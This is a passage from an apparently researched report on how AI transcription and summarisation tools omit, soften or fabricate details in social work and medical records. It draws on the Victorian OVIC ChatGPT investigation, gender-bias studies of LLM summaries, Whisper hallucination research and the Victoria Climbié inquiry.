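Checklists for grading summaries can also focus more on overstatement than understatement. The one in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty. Four cover only overstatement, such as a summary that drops "may" or "suggests" and so makes a conclusion sound stronger. The other two, on likelihoods and on who made a claim, could also catch understatement, but neither targets it specifically. This focus makes sense for science news, where exaggeration is the familiar problem. Someone checking a case record also has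 to look for eyewitness accounts that have been reworded as concerns.

### The doll in the Victorian court report

The clearest documented example comes from *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria.

The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, none of them against the child. Within days of learning of the charges, the state's child protection service judged the risk to the child unacceptable and went to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. In or around September 2023, before the court had settled longer-term arrangements, a child protection worker wrote a Protection Application Report, which the court uses to decide whether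 a child needs protection and, if so, what kind of order to make. The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off before it went to the court.

The report first described the father's reported use of a doll for sexual purposes. A later passage presented the same doll as a strength of the family, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" and so supported the child's development. According to the department that runs the service, this passage also reduced sexually deviant and violent behaviour to "alleged misconduct" and described the adults' parenting as caring and supportive.

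Each phrase is hard to fault on its own. A doll is an age-appropriate toy for a young child, and even "alleged" is arguably right, since a charge is not a conviction. The report misleads by using "misconduct", which could equally describe false expense claims, and by counting the doll in the parents' favour. A check for omissions would not have caught this, because the report did mention the sexual use of the doll. A magistrate who read every page would see the contradiction, but someone who turned straight to the family's strengths would read about the toys and not about how the doll was used.

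One of the department's lawyers read the report about a week after it was submitted, on the day of a further hearing. The lawyer found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected ChatGPT. The worker admitted using it to save time and to turn dot points into full paragraphs, but denied entering personal information and claimed to have checked and edited the output. Colleagues indicated that the worker had typed clients' names into the tool when showing them how it worked. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had also entered names and other personal information when drafting this report. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one.

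The department's logs showed only which staff had visited the ChatGPT website, so nobody recovered the worker's prompts or ChatGPT's replies, and nobody can compare the draft with its source. OVIC attributed the doll passage to ChatGPT partly because it thought no human practitioner could reasonably have written anything so inappropriate. That is plausible but not certain, and the department referred to "potential ChatGPT use and/or poor practice".

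The errors did not change any decision by the child protection service or the court, probably partly because the child was already out of the parents' care. The same paragraph in a report on a child still living at home could have done more harm.

The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. Senior staff found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, in court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. The signs included overly positive descriptions, American spelling and nonsensical references. One document praised a parent's "genuine care and unwavering dedication". Another may have erred in the opposite direction, describing a family home's pizza boxes, mildew and overflowing bins in lurid detail. The department had wider concerns about the unit's risk assessments, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage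 came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, so the 100 cases are suspected rather than confirmed. The reviewers judged that none of the other documents affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the first report had, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, on the accuracy and the security of personal information, and issued six orders. The department had to:

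- tell child protection staff by 24 September 2024 not to use web-based text generators or similar external tools for their work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026;
- scan regularly for similar tools over the same two years, so that it could block those too;
- keep Microsoft 365 Copilot from child protection staff for the same period;
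- notify OVIC as it carried out each of these steps;
- report on how well they were working every six months, from March 2025 to September 2026.

The department accepted the breaches and the orders, but called the affair an isolated incident and wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI "to generate content for sensitive work matters". OVIC replied that it had found staff doing this. The department's own logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Ten of them answered when the department emailed to ask what they had used it for. The number of users makes "isolated" hard to defend as a description of ChatGPT use in general.

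Little has been published since. Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that in October 2024 the minister for children told members that the department was implementing OVIC's requirements. A member asked her to guarantee that the department had identified every child protection document that AI might have drafted. She replied that she had asked the department the same question and repeated its assurances about OVIC's recommendations, but she did not explicitly guarantee it. An archived copy of OVIC's page on the case from August 2026 shows no update after September 2024. The two-year blocks expired last month, and there seems to be no public account of how well they worked or what, if anything, has replaced them.

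### The same care needs, as a man's and as a woman's

One court report cannot show how often models soften what they summarise. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), the source of the LSE finding about women's care needs mentioned earlier, examined part of that question with an experiment on real records.

Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's files for 2010 to 2020. He used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the gender swapped, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who cannot get around her flat unaided became an otherwise identical Mr Smith. He discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched, which left 617. Four models then summarised both versions of each description at six length settings, giving 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press release incorrectly gives 29,616 pairs.)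 Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

Apart from gender, the two versions of a portrait contained the same information, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model. Rickman rated the summaries with two sentiment classifiers, programs that score how positive or negative a text is, and used a mixed-effects regression to estimate the effect of gender while allowing for some people's portraits being gloomier than others. Rickman also compared the counts of single words and of words grouped by theme, correcting for the thousands of comparisons involved. A single word counted as different only if a regression and a corrected significance test both showed a difference.

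Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure. For example, it used 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men. Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | 5% more for men |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | 8% more for men |
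| "Unable" | 276 | 373 | 35% more for men |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 | 59% more for men |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 | 18 times as many for men |

Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive, by 0.042 on one classifier and 0.007 on the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are small, and the two classifiers' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09), so the word counts are better evidence.

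In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the person's gender was changed to female, Gemma described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care", despite "her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary recorded that he went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary described a "healthcare journey" with "subsequent health complications". Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the differences, so they are not typical of Gemma's output, but a care manager who read both summaries of the 84-year-old would probably visit the man first.

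The illnesses in Gemma's summaries about the men were in the source, and its summaries about the women left them out or made them vaguer. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms missing from the originals and found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million possible instances. The phrase "health complications" both leaves out the specific illness and refers to it vaguely, which is one reason softening and omission are hard to count separately.

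The experiment compared summaries about women with summaries about men, but compared neither with a standard for how serious the wording should be, a limit that its publicity tended to obscure. A model that softened everyone's needs equally would pass, so Llama 3's clean result shows that it treated the sexes alike, not that it preserved the seriousness of what the social workers wrote. The models were also small (Gemma and Llama 3 had seven or eight billion parameters), and the texts were under 500 words. Rickman measured wording, not care decisions. Finding out whether such wording sways readers would require a separate experiment with readers. Rickman also removed every text that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation described, and this leaves a further gap for child protection.

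Google first responded that its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* adds that the company pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already current, and that it had never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. Both points are reasonable. Technology Magazine also reported that the AI systems in more than half of England's councils systematically underplay women's health concerns, which the study does not show. More than half of councils use language models, but LSE itself noted that it is unclear which ones. Rickman recommends that regulators require suppliers to measure bias in whatever model they use, so these objections do not weaken the recommendation. The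 code for measuring that bias is public.

### Certainty tends to rise while tone drifts towards neutral

Research on other kinds of text mostly suggests that models make claims sound more certain than the source does. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical individual rater's did, although the raters did not agree with each other very well. In one example, an X-ray report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite gave it as the explanation.

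On the X-ray sentences, the models changed the certainty in 12.5% to 38.3% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Four of the five models made statements more certain 1.5 to 3 times as often as they made them less certain, while Llama 3.3 more often made them less certain. These rates would overestimate the changes in ordinary notes, because half the sentences were chosen for containing a word such as "suggests". When the models rewrote the findings section of whole reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences, though Belem and colleagues had not validated that measurement as thoroughly. At those rates, notes of 18 statements, like the one from the home visit, would average between about one changed statement in every three notes and one in nearly every note.

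Case records pass through several drafts, and repeated paraphrasing can compound changes in certainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the X-ray sentences once, 20% came out more certain than the original. After five rounds, each starting from the last, 40% did. Larger models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of about as many X-ray sentences as Haiku did. Telling the models to keep the original certainty, along with two other instructions, reduced hardening in paraphrases of scientific findings from 26.7% to 19.4%, but softening only from about 24% to about 21%. A supplier who adds such an instruction to a template may remove a good part of the hardening but leave most of the softening.

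Other research also finds that summaries can harden claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared human-written summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds that a summary stated a broad general conclusion were almost five times as high for the models. Hedges in spoken language, which most case notes start from, may be especially likely to disappear. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. People are more likely to tell a social worker "I dunno, he sort of pushed her, I suppose" than to say that something "may possibly have occurred", and a summariser can easily drop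 the "dunno" and the "suppose" as noise.

The evidence on tone is more mixed. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of the summaries turned a negative interview into a neutral one, but 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral interview negative, so the net drift was slight. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. *CLEAR* (2025) likewise found that a model asked to improve argumentative texts tended to make them more neutral. A summary that sounds neutral can still steer its reader through what it stresses and leaves out. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, found that news summaries by language models often framed events in this way more than human-written ones did.

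Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested how using a model to write or edit changes people's work. Among people writing about whether money brings happiness, heavy use of a chatbot raised the number of essays that took no side by nearly 70%. In a separate experiment on student essays, editing by models roughly doubled both positive and negative wording, so neutral conclusions and emotive vocabulary can evidently occur together. Even a request to correct only the grammar could change the meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". The corrected version reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". A social worker who asks a tool to tidy a finished note is making a similar request.

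Together, these findings suggest that the typical distorted sentence in a case record may make an event sound less serious but more certain than the original did. For example, "I think he might have had his hands round her neck" becomes "There was a physical altercation," which drops both the speaker's doubt and the detail about the hands. A test that rates sentences on a single scale from weak to strong might show no change, because the two shifts could cancel out.

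### Causes that nobody has tested on case records

Several things could make a model soften an account of abuse, though there is little direct evidence for any of them. One is the template's tone, mentioned earlier. Another is brevity, which favours general words such as "incident" over specific details. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may learn the conventions of each kind of writing in training, and that the later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people like, may favour decisive prose. They tested neither idea, but they found that a model's own opinion of a claim had almost no bearing on whether the model hardened or softened it.

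Safety training is a plausible cause of softened wording in sexual or violent accounts, because developers teach models not to produce such material. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. When successive OpenAI models continued open-ended prompts about women and men, models between GPT-2 and text-davinci-002 produced 14 groups of completions with "rape" or "raped" among their main terms. One small group remained in text-davinci-003, and explicit content of this kind disappeared in later models. But a model that avoids inventing violence unprompted could well still summarise a mother's account of it faithfully.

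Many providers run content filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. No published study seems to have measured how these filters affect accounts of abuse in case notes. If a filter blocks a summary outright, the worker knows something has gone wrong. It would be worse if a model avoided explicit words and wrote "inappropriate touching" where a child had described rape, because nothing in the sentence would alert the worker to the change. It is unknown whether current tools do this, but a supplier could test for it fairly cheaply with invented transcripts.

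### Respectful wording and precise wording

Some softening is deliberate. People in England have a right to see most of what a council writes about them, and adults who grew up in care sometimes read their files decades later. Words such as "manipulative", "hard to engage" or "a wanderer" can hurt them, and can prejudice the next worker before she has met the person. Social workers therefore learn to write person-centred records, which describe someone as a person with particular needs and strengths rather than as a diagnosis or a problem. A father who reads a fair account of himself is also more likely to let the social worker in at the next visit.

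Softer wording is often more precise. "Bit a care worker twice on Tuesday" is kinder and more useful than "aggressive". In one of Rickman's pairs, contrary to the study's overall pattern, Gemma called a man "a disabled individual" and his female counterpart "a wheelchair user". Her description is surely better, because a care manager can infer from it that doorways and stairs may be a problem. Direct language is not always informative, so counting words like "disabled" can misclassify good practice as softening.

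Courteous wording can conflict with accuracy when a record describes acts and their consequences. "Requires assistance with daily living" is courteous, but it covers both a woman who needs help with her buttons and one who could not get out of bed in a fire. "They have a volatile relationship" avoids blaming anyone, which makes it a poor description when one partner strangled the other. A workable rule is to be generous in describing people and exact about what they did, what happened to them and what they cannot do. A template could include that rule, but models may not follow it, since they only partially followed the instruction to preserve certainty.

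The rule is hardest to apply when the person's own words play down the danger. Suppose a mother says that her partner "was just a bit rough", and the worker can see finger-shaped bruises on both her arms. Quoting her respects her account, but a draft that contains only the quotation is badly misleading about the visit, even though it matches the recording. A draft that replaces her words with "assault" attributes a finding to her that she did not make. The record needs her exact words alongside a description of the bruises, which only the worker can supply.

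## Fabricated details: what a draft adds

If a mother says her partner was "a bit rough" and the draft reads "Mother reported an assault", the draft contains a fabricated detail. Her partner may well have assaulted her, but she never said so, and a barrister who asks her about the reported assault in the family court may conclude that she has changed her story.

Fabricated details get into a draft in at least four ways. Speech recognition software can turn noise or silence into words. A language model can add an event that never happened. It can present an inference, or somebody else's account, as something the worker saw. It can also put text under a heading because the template has that heading. The finished note rarely shows which of these happened. Anyone trying to prevent the errors needs to know, because a better language model can do little about a faulty transcript.

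### Words where nobody spoke

The misheard "now" in the earlier example began with a real word, but speech recognisers also produce text when nobody is talking. OpenAI's Whisper, which did the transcribing for Magic Notes in Camden's 2025 pilot, has two parts. An encoder converts the audio into numbers, and a decoder, which is a kind of language model, writes text from those numbers piece by piece. When the speech is clear, the audio largely determines the text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the signal is weak or absent, the decoder falls back on what it learned about which words tend to follow which. Because it was trained to write fluent text, it does so even without clear speech to transcribe.

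In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to Zolkepli, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of those, 38%, or roughly 50, were explicitly harmful, for instance because they described violence. The errors were more common for speakers who paused for longer, which is worrying for social work, where people often fall silent because the subject is painful.

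Invented sentences can fit the surrounding text well. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. Where one interviewee described her mother's death, Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much."

Newer tests show that the fault persists. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, and it produced words for 26 of them. It also produced words for 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other non-speech sounds. Other researchers have found quite different rates for the same model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of 40.3%, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse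 AutoEncoders*. The studies use different test sounds and different counting rules, with some researchers counting a stray full stop as output and others counting only words.

None of these percentages applies directly to a home visit, where somebody is usually talking. Zolkepli also searched real recordings for clips in which Whisper wrote words over non-speech or got stuck repeating itself. The search found these errors in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, but in only 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech. A visit recorded by a phone on a kitchen table, with a television on and a toddler in the room, is much more like the meetings. An accuracy figure from clean recordings would therefore be almost useless for estimating how often this error happens on home visits.

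Changing the recogniser may not solve the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other systems produced text for 25% to 36% of files containing only noise. Deepgram, which Newcastle uses, was not among the four. Training a recogniser to write nothing during silence can also make it omit real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of the phrases spoken in another set of clips, against 70% for the original. It produced nothing for 58% of the clips of repeated speech, so it might drop a child's "no, no, no" entirely.

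Better repairs exist. Zolkepli trained Whisper on audio without speech and on clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Invented words over silence fell to 2.4%, and the share of spoken phrases recovered rose to 83%, but the repaired model still wrote words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without a voice. Aparin and colleagues cut their 86.88% rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a reduction of more than 80%. A council would have to ask its supplier whether the tool includes any of these repairs.

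### The false entries that social workers described

The main evidence from social work is *Scribe and prejudice?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. The institute's researchers held 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers who used the tools, and the rest were with managers who bought or evaluated them and outside experts. The researchers coded the interviews by theme, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026).

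In the most serious example, a tool recorded signs of suicidal thoughts in a client who had "at no point" talked about suicide, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The worker noticed and removed the entry, but said it "could have had implications further on down the road" if it had gone into the case note. Another interviewee had seen wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat on a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, quotes a worker whose transcripts might refer to "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child was talking about their parents fighting.

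These examples probably have different causes. The fishfingers look like misheard speech. Somebody may really have talked about the cat, in which case the draft was accurate but included a detail it should have left out. The suicidal thoughts seem to have been invented, and nobody has established how the tool came to record them. A plausible explanation is that a language model writes what usually appears in similar documents, and notes about distressed adults very often mention suicide, if only to rule it out. A client's remark that she can't see the point of getting up in the morning could then lead the model to add suicidal thoughts she never mentioned.

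Interviews like these are good evidence that an error happens and of how it looks to the person who finds it. They cannot give an error rate, because nobody counted the notes without errors. Workers are likely to remember an invented suicide risk better than they remember accurate notes, which would make errors seem more common, but they can only describe the errors they noticed, which would make errors seem rarer. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that no interviewee reported such errors getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like them in colleagues' work. Those colleagues presumably would not have reported such errors in their own records either.

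Retelling can also make a single case look like several. CARE wrote in its summary that false warnings of suicidal thoughts had appeared in official records "in some cases", whereas Bruff described one instance, which the worker corrected before it reached the council's system. Councils could count these errors themselves, but Bruff said their evaluations tend to focus on time saved.

The companies usually answer that a professional checks every draft, a principle that Bruff found throughout the interviews with industry. The councils that buy the tools give the same assurance. Camden Council's *Full Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) describes the output as a first draft that must always have a "real-person check", with the transcript available for comparison. Beam, the maker of Magic Notes, automates part of the checking through the citations described earlier. These should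 help a worker catch an invented event, since the reference for "suicidal thoughts" will lead to a passage about something else. They don't help with misheard speech, which can be confirmed only from the recording because the transcript already contains the wrong words.

### One note in three

The audit of three medical scribes by Fox and colleagues, described earlier, searched every note in a fixed set, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate. Of the 565 notes on 142 staged consultations, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified error. In a clinic, scribes could often take a name or appointment date from patient records, but these scribes had none. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

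The lead author works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and a high error rate is good for that business. However, the study did not test the company's own products, and Fox and colleagues released their prompts and all 618 findings, with the evidence for each, so a sceptical supplier can check them. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same two clinicians also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates mentioned earlier, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything flagged.

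The "one note in three" figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is about what counts as an error. In a sample of 115 notes, the panel of models found errors in 28%. One of its two main models, working alone under the same strict instructions, found errors in 55%. The other, under the lenient instructions described earlier, found something to correct in 97%. The figure is therefore the share of notes in which a reviewer who tried to dismiss the error could not do so. Nobody measured how many of the notes would have misled a doctor.

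Many of these errors are fabrications, including inferences written as observations. In ten telephone consultations, two of the three scribes recorded the findings of a physical examination. In one consultation, the doctor says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. This probably happens because doctors' notes usually separate what the patient reports from what the doctor finds, and a description of a rash looks like a finding. The scribe then records the patient's description as the doctor's observation. Unlike the hardening described earlier, which changes how sure a speaker seems, this error credits the wrong person with a description that may be accurate.

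A similar error could easily occur in social work. Camden allows Magic Notes for telephone check-ins as well as home visits, according to Camden Adult Social Care's *Recording meetings*. Suppose a father says on the phone that the baby is asleep and the flat is tidy, and the draft reads "Baby asleep in cot. Home clean and tidy." A later reader would believe that a social worker had seen the baby.

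Several of the most common groups of errors in the audit consist of details that the notes added:

| What the note added | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name or sex for the patient | 93 | 34 | 3 |
| A calendar date for "yesterday" and the like | 44 | 17 | 2 |
| Examination findings from a telephone call | 42 | 10 | 2 |
| A planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 3 |
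| Advice that nobody gave, or a denial that nobody made | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| A choice of treatments recorded as issued | 14 | 4 | 2 |

There are more findings than separate mistakes, because several of the twelve searches could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 93 findings about identity come from about 49 errors, and the 42 about examinations from about 13. They also couldn't say how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone, so the ten can't be converted into a rate.

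A draft can record something that was only discussed as if it had happened. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in clinic that day. In another, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note read "Thumb spica applied". Social workers constantly talk about plans. With a small change in wording, a draft could turn "We could ask the school to keep an eye on him" into "School is monitoring him", and then nobody would ask the school.

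The scribe with the fewest errors invented no dates and recorded no examinations for telephone calls, but it worked from transcripts, while the other two worked from audio. This difference is one reason Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products. Speech recognition may explain part of the gap in errors, but the study's design cannot separate its effect from differences between the products.

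### Headings that invite an answer

When a name was inaudible or nobody had stated the patient's sex, the scribes tended to make up the missing detail. One note gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A man who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as a 32-year-old woman. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A hospital relying on that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

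Templates encourage such inventions because a heading is part of the text that the model continues. After "Allergies:", a medical note usually gives the name of a drug or "none known", and rarely "could not hear the answer". Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes correctly marked a detail as unknown, so the examples show that the failure occurs but not how often a blank heading leads to it.

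Suppose a family assessment has the heading "Domestic abuse", but the partner never left the room during the visit and the worker decided not to ask. "None disclosed" would be literally true, but most readers will assume that somebody asked. "Mother denied any domestic abuse" would be a fabrication. Inventing a denial does more damage than omitting a true one, the error discussed earlier, because the next worker may decide not to raise the subject again.

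Headings for actions can also prompt additions, some of them welcome. At a demonstration in Camden, two practitioners role-played a conversation in which the "resident" mentioned in passing that they struggled slightly to use their phone. Neither practitioner picked up on the remark, but the summary listed looking into technology training as a potential action. Camden Council called this "a clear benefit of the approach".

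The tool caught the kind of passing remark that drafts can lose, and it labelled the training as a possibility. But nobody in the role-play had proposed training, and the resident had not said that they wanted any. If the worker pastes the line under "Agreed actions", it becomes a fabricated detail. A reviewer six months later may ask why the council never arranged the training, or note that the resident failed to take it up. Little harm follows when the training concerns a phone, but a father who appears to have ignored an agreed course on managing anger could find it held against him in court. Suggestions and the record of what people agreed therefore belong in separate places, and only the worker can move a line from one to the other.

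### After the recording has gone

Fabrication may seem the least dangerous of the three kinds of error because a reader can check an invented sentence, whereas an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. Evidence on automated checking supports this. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. Depending on the instructions, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered detail, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, which is little better than chance. A worker who took part in the conversation can also spot an invention from memory, since she will probably remember that her client never mentioned suicide.

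But somebody has to make the comparison while the source still exists. Camden's recordings disappear from Magic Notes after 30 days, and a case conference may meet in the third month. By then, nobody can tell from "Baby asleep in cot" whether the worker stood beside the cot or the father described it over the phone, unless the worker remembers the call or the file shows that the contact was by phone.

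Checking also removes the least dangerous inventions first. Anyone would notice a patient called Gemzar, or the body temperature of 13.7°C that one scribe recorded as a measurement. A pain "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026" is plausible enough that few people would question it, even though the patient had said only that it started yesterday. Fox and colleagues expect doctors to overlook such details, though they did not test this. Their panel rated only two of the 44 invented dates as important. A wrong date could matter far more in child protection, where the date of a bruise can show which adult was looking after the child.

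An invented detail can also stop people from asking questions. If a note doesn't mention the baby, a careful manager may wonder whether anyone has seen the baby and send somebody to check. She has no reason to do this if the note falsely says the baby was asleep. Invented risks are more likely to be discovered than invented reassurances, because an entry about suicidal thoughts should prompt a call, and the client can then say she never had any.

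Keeping recordings until a case closes would let people check more of these sentences, but would also leave hours of a family's private conversation on a company's servers. A simpler precaution is to attribute each statement to the person who made it, as with the father who said he had stopped drinking. "Father said by phone that the baby was asleep" takes a few more words, but a manager who reads it in the third month knows that nobody from the council saw the baby that day.

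## How record errors reached later decisions in child protection inquiries

People left out, softened and invented facts in case records long before language models did. Some of the best evidence of how these errors affect later decisions comes from British inquiries into the deaths of children already known to the authorities. The audits of AI scribes examine only the notes, whereas an inquiry can collect the first description of an injury and the later documents based on it, then ask the people who read them what they decided and why.

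### A diagnosis that lost its grounds

Victoria Climbié died in London on 25 February 2000, aged eight, with 128 injuries. Her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, and Carl John Manning, who shared his home with them, had murdered her. Kouao had posed as Victoria's mother. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) found that four social services departments, two police child protection teams and two hospitals had dealt with Victoria. By the end, they knew little more about her than the first had known ten months earlier.

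On 14 July 1999, the daughter of Victoria's childminder noticed bruises and cuts on Victoria and took her to the Central Middlesex Hospital. Dr Ekundayo Ajayi-Obe, a paediatric registrar, examined her, wrote about seven pages of notes and drew a body map. She recorded scars from about two days to several weeks or possibly months old, infected cuts on the fingers, and bloodshot eyes. There were marks on the back and buttocks, where children seldom hurt themselves at play. Victoria indicated that she had scratched herself, but Ajayi-Obe thought this could explain only some of the marks. Ajayi-Obe strongly suspected abuse, admitted Victoria and telephoned social services in the London borough of Brent. That evening the police placed Victoria under police protection, an emergency power that prevented Kouao from removing her from the ward.

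At about eight o'clock Dr Ruby Schwartz, the consultant responsible for child protection at the hospital, examined Victoria with Kouao present and diagnosed scabies, an itchy skin infestation. Another registrar, Dr Anita Modi, wrote up the examination in a third of a page. She recorded "no child protection concerns" and asked for a skin swab and a dermatologist's opinion, but nobody obtained either.

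Dr Charlotte Dempster, a locum working a single shift, was the only doctor on the ward the next morning. She relied on Modi's note and a verbal handover. She told Michelle Hines, a Brent social worker, about the diagnosis, and Hines told the police, who ended the protection at 10.40am, less than a day after it began. Around midday Hines's manager, Ms Roper, agreed to drop the statutory investigation into whether Victoria was suffering significant harm. It had not yet started. Roper wanted the diagnosis in writing, so Dempster faxed a letter.

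| Writer | What the record contained | What its reader could not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ajayi-Obe, 14 July | Seven pages and a body map, with marks of many ages on many parts of the body | |
| Modi, for Schwartz, that evening | A third of a page: scabies, no child protection concerns, two further checks needed | How Kouao had explained the injuries |
| Dempster, 15 July | A short letter: scratch marks "all due to scabies", family homeless, child not at school | That the further checks had not happened, and the signs of neglect in the notes |
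| Roper, 16 July | A closure note: the marks are eczema | Which illness the doctors had diagnosed |

Small changes in wording caused much of the damage. Schwartz accepted at the inquiry that scabies could not explain every mark, and attributed the others to old insect bites and ordinary knocks. Dempster's letter attributed only the "scratch marks" to scabies and did not mention the others. The police officer who lifted the protection believed that scabies had caused all the injuries. Roper's note likewise refers to "the marks on the child" without excluding any.

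Each document was a reasonable summary of the one before it. Laming found it easy to see why Dempster wrote what she did, because little in Modi's note suggested cause for concern. Someone who compared the letter only with that note might have flagged little except the missing skin checks, which mattered because Brent would have learned from them that the diagnosis was not settled. A comparison with Ajayi-Obe's seven pages would have shown that the letter left out almost everything that pointed to danger.

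The errors began with Schwartz's diagnosis, before the note. Schwartz told the inquiry that she had still been worried about "other forms" of abuse and that it was a disaster that the note didn't show this. Modi agreed that "no physical abuse issues" would have been more accurate. Laming, however, thought the note reflected fairly accurately what Schwartz had concluded at the time. He accepted that Victoria had scabies but found that Schwartz had failed to recognise visible signs of physical abuse. Even a perfect record of Schwartz's opinion would therefore have reassured Brent. But a fuller letter could have shown Hines that two doctors had examined Victoria on the same day and disagreed, and what each had seen.

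It is uncertain whether Hines would have acted on such a letter. She already knew about bruises on Victoria's feet, arms, legs and buttocks, but she knew very little about scabies and did not feel able to dispute a highly respected consultant. Roper said in evidence that she would have expected the investigation to continue if she had known that Kouao had asked the childminder to keep Victoria for good and had suggested that Victoria had cut herself with razor blades. The hospital's notes contained at least the first of these facts, so on Roper's account leaving it out was a consequential error. But she also said that the body map, which the hospital had faxed and she had not seen, contained nothing that would have made her think again, a statement Laming called remarkable.

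Ten days after the first admission, Kouao took Victoria to a second hospital, the North Middlesex, with scalds to her head and face. Kouao said that Victoria had poured hot water over herself to stop the itching from scabies, the diagnosis that had explained away her earlier injuries.

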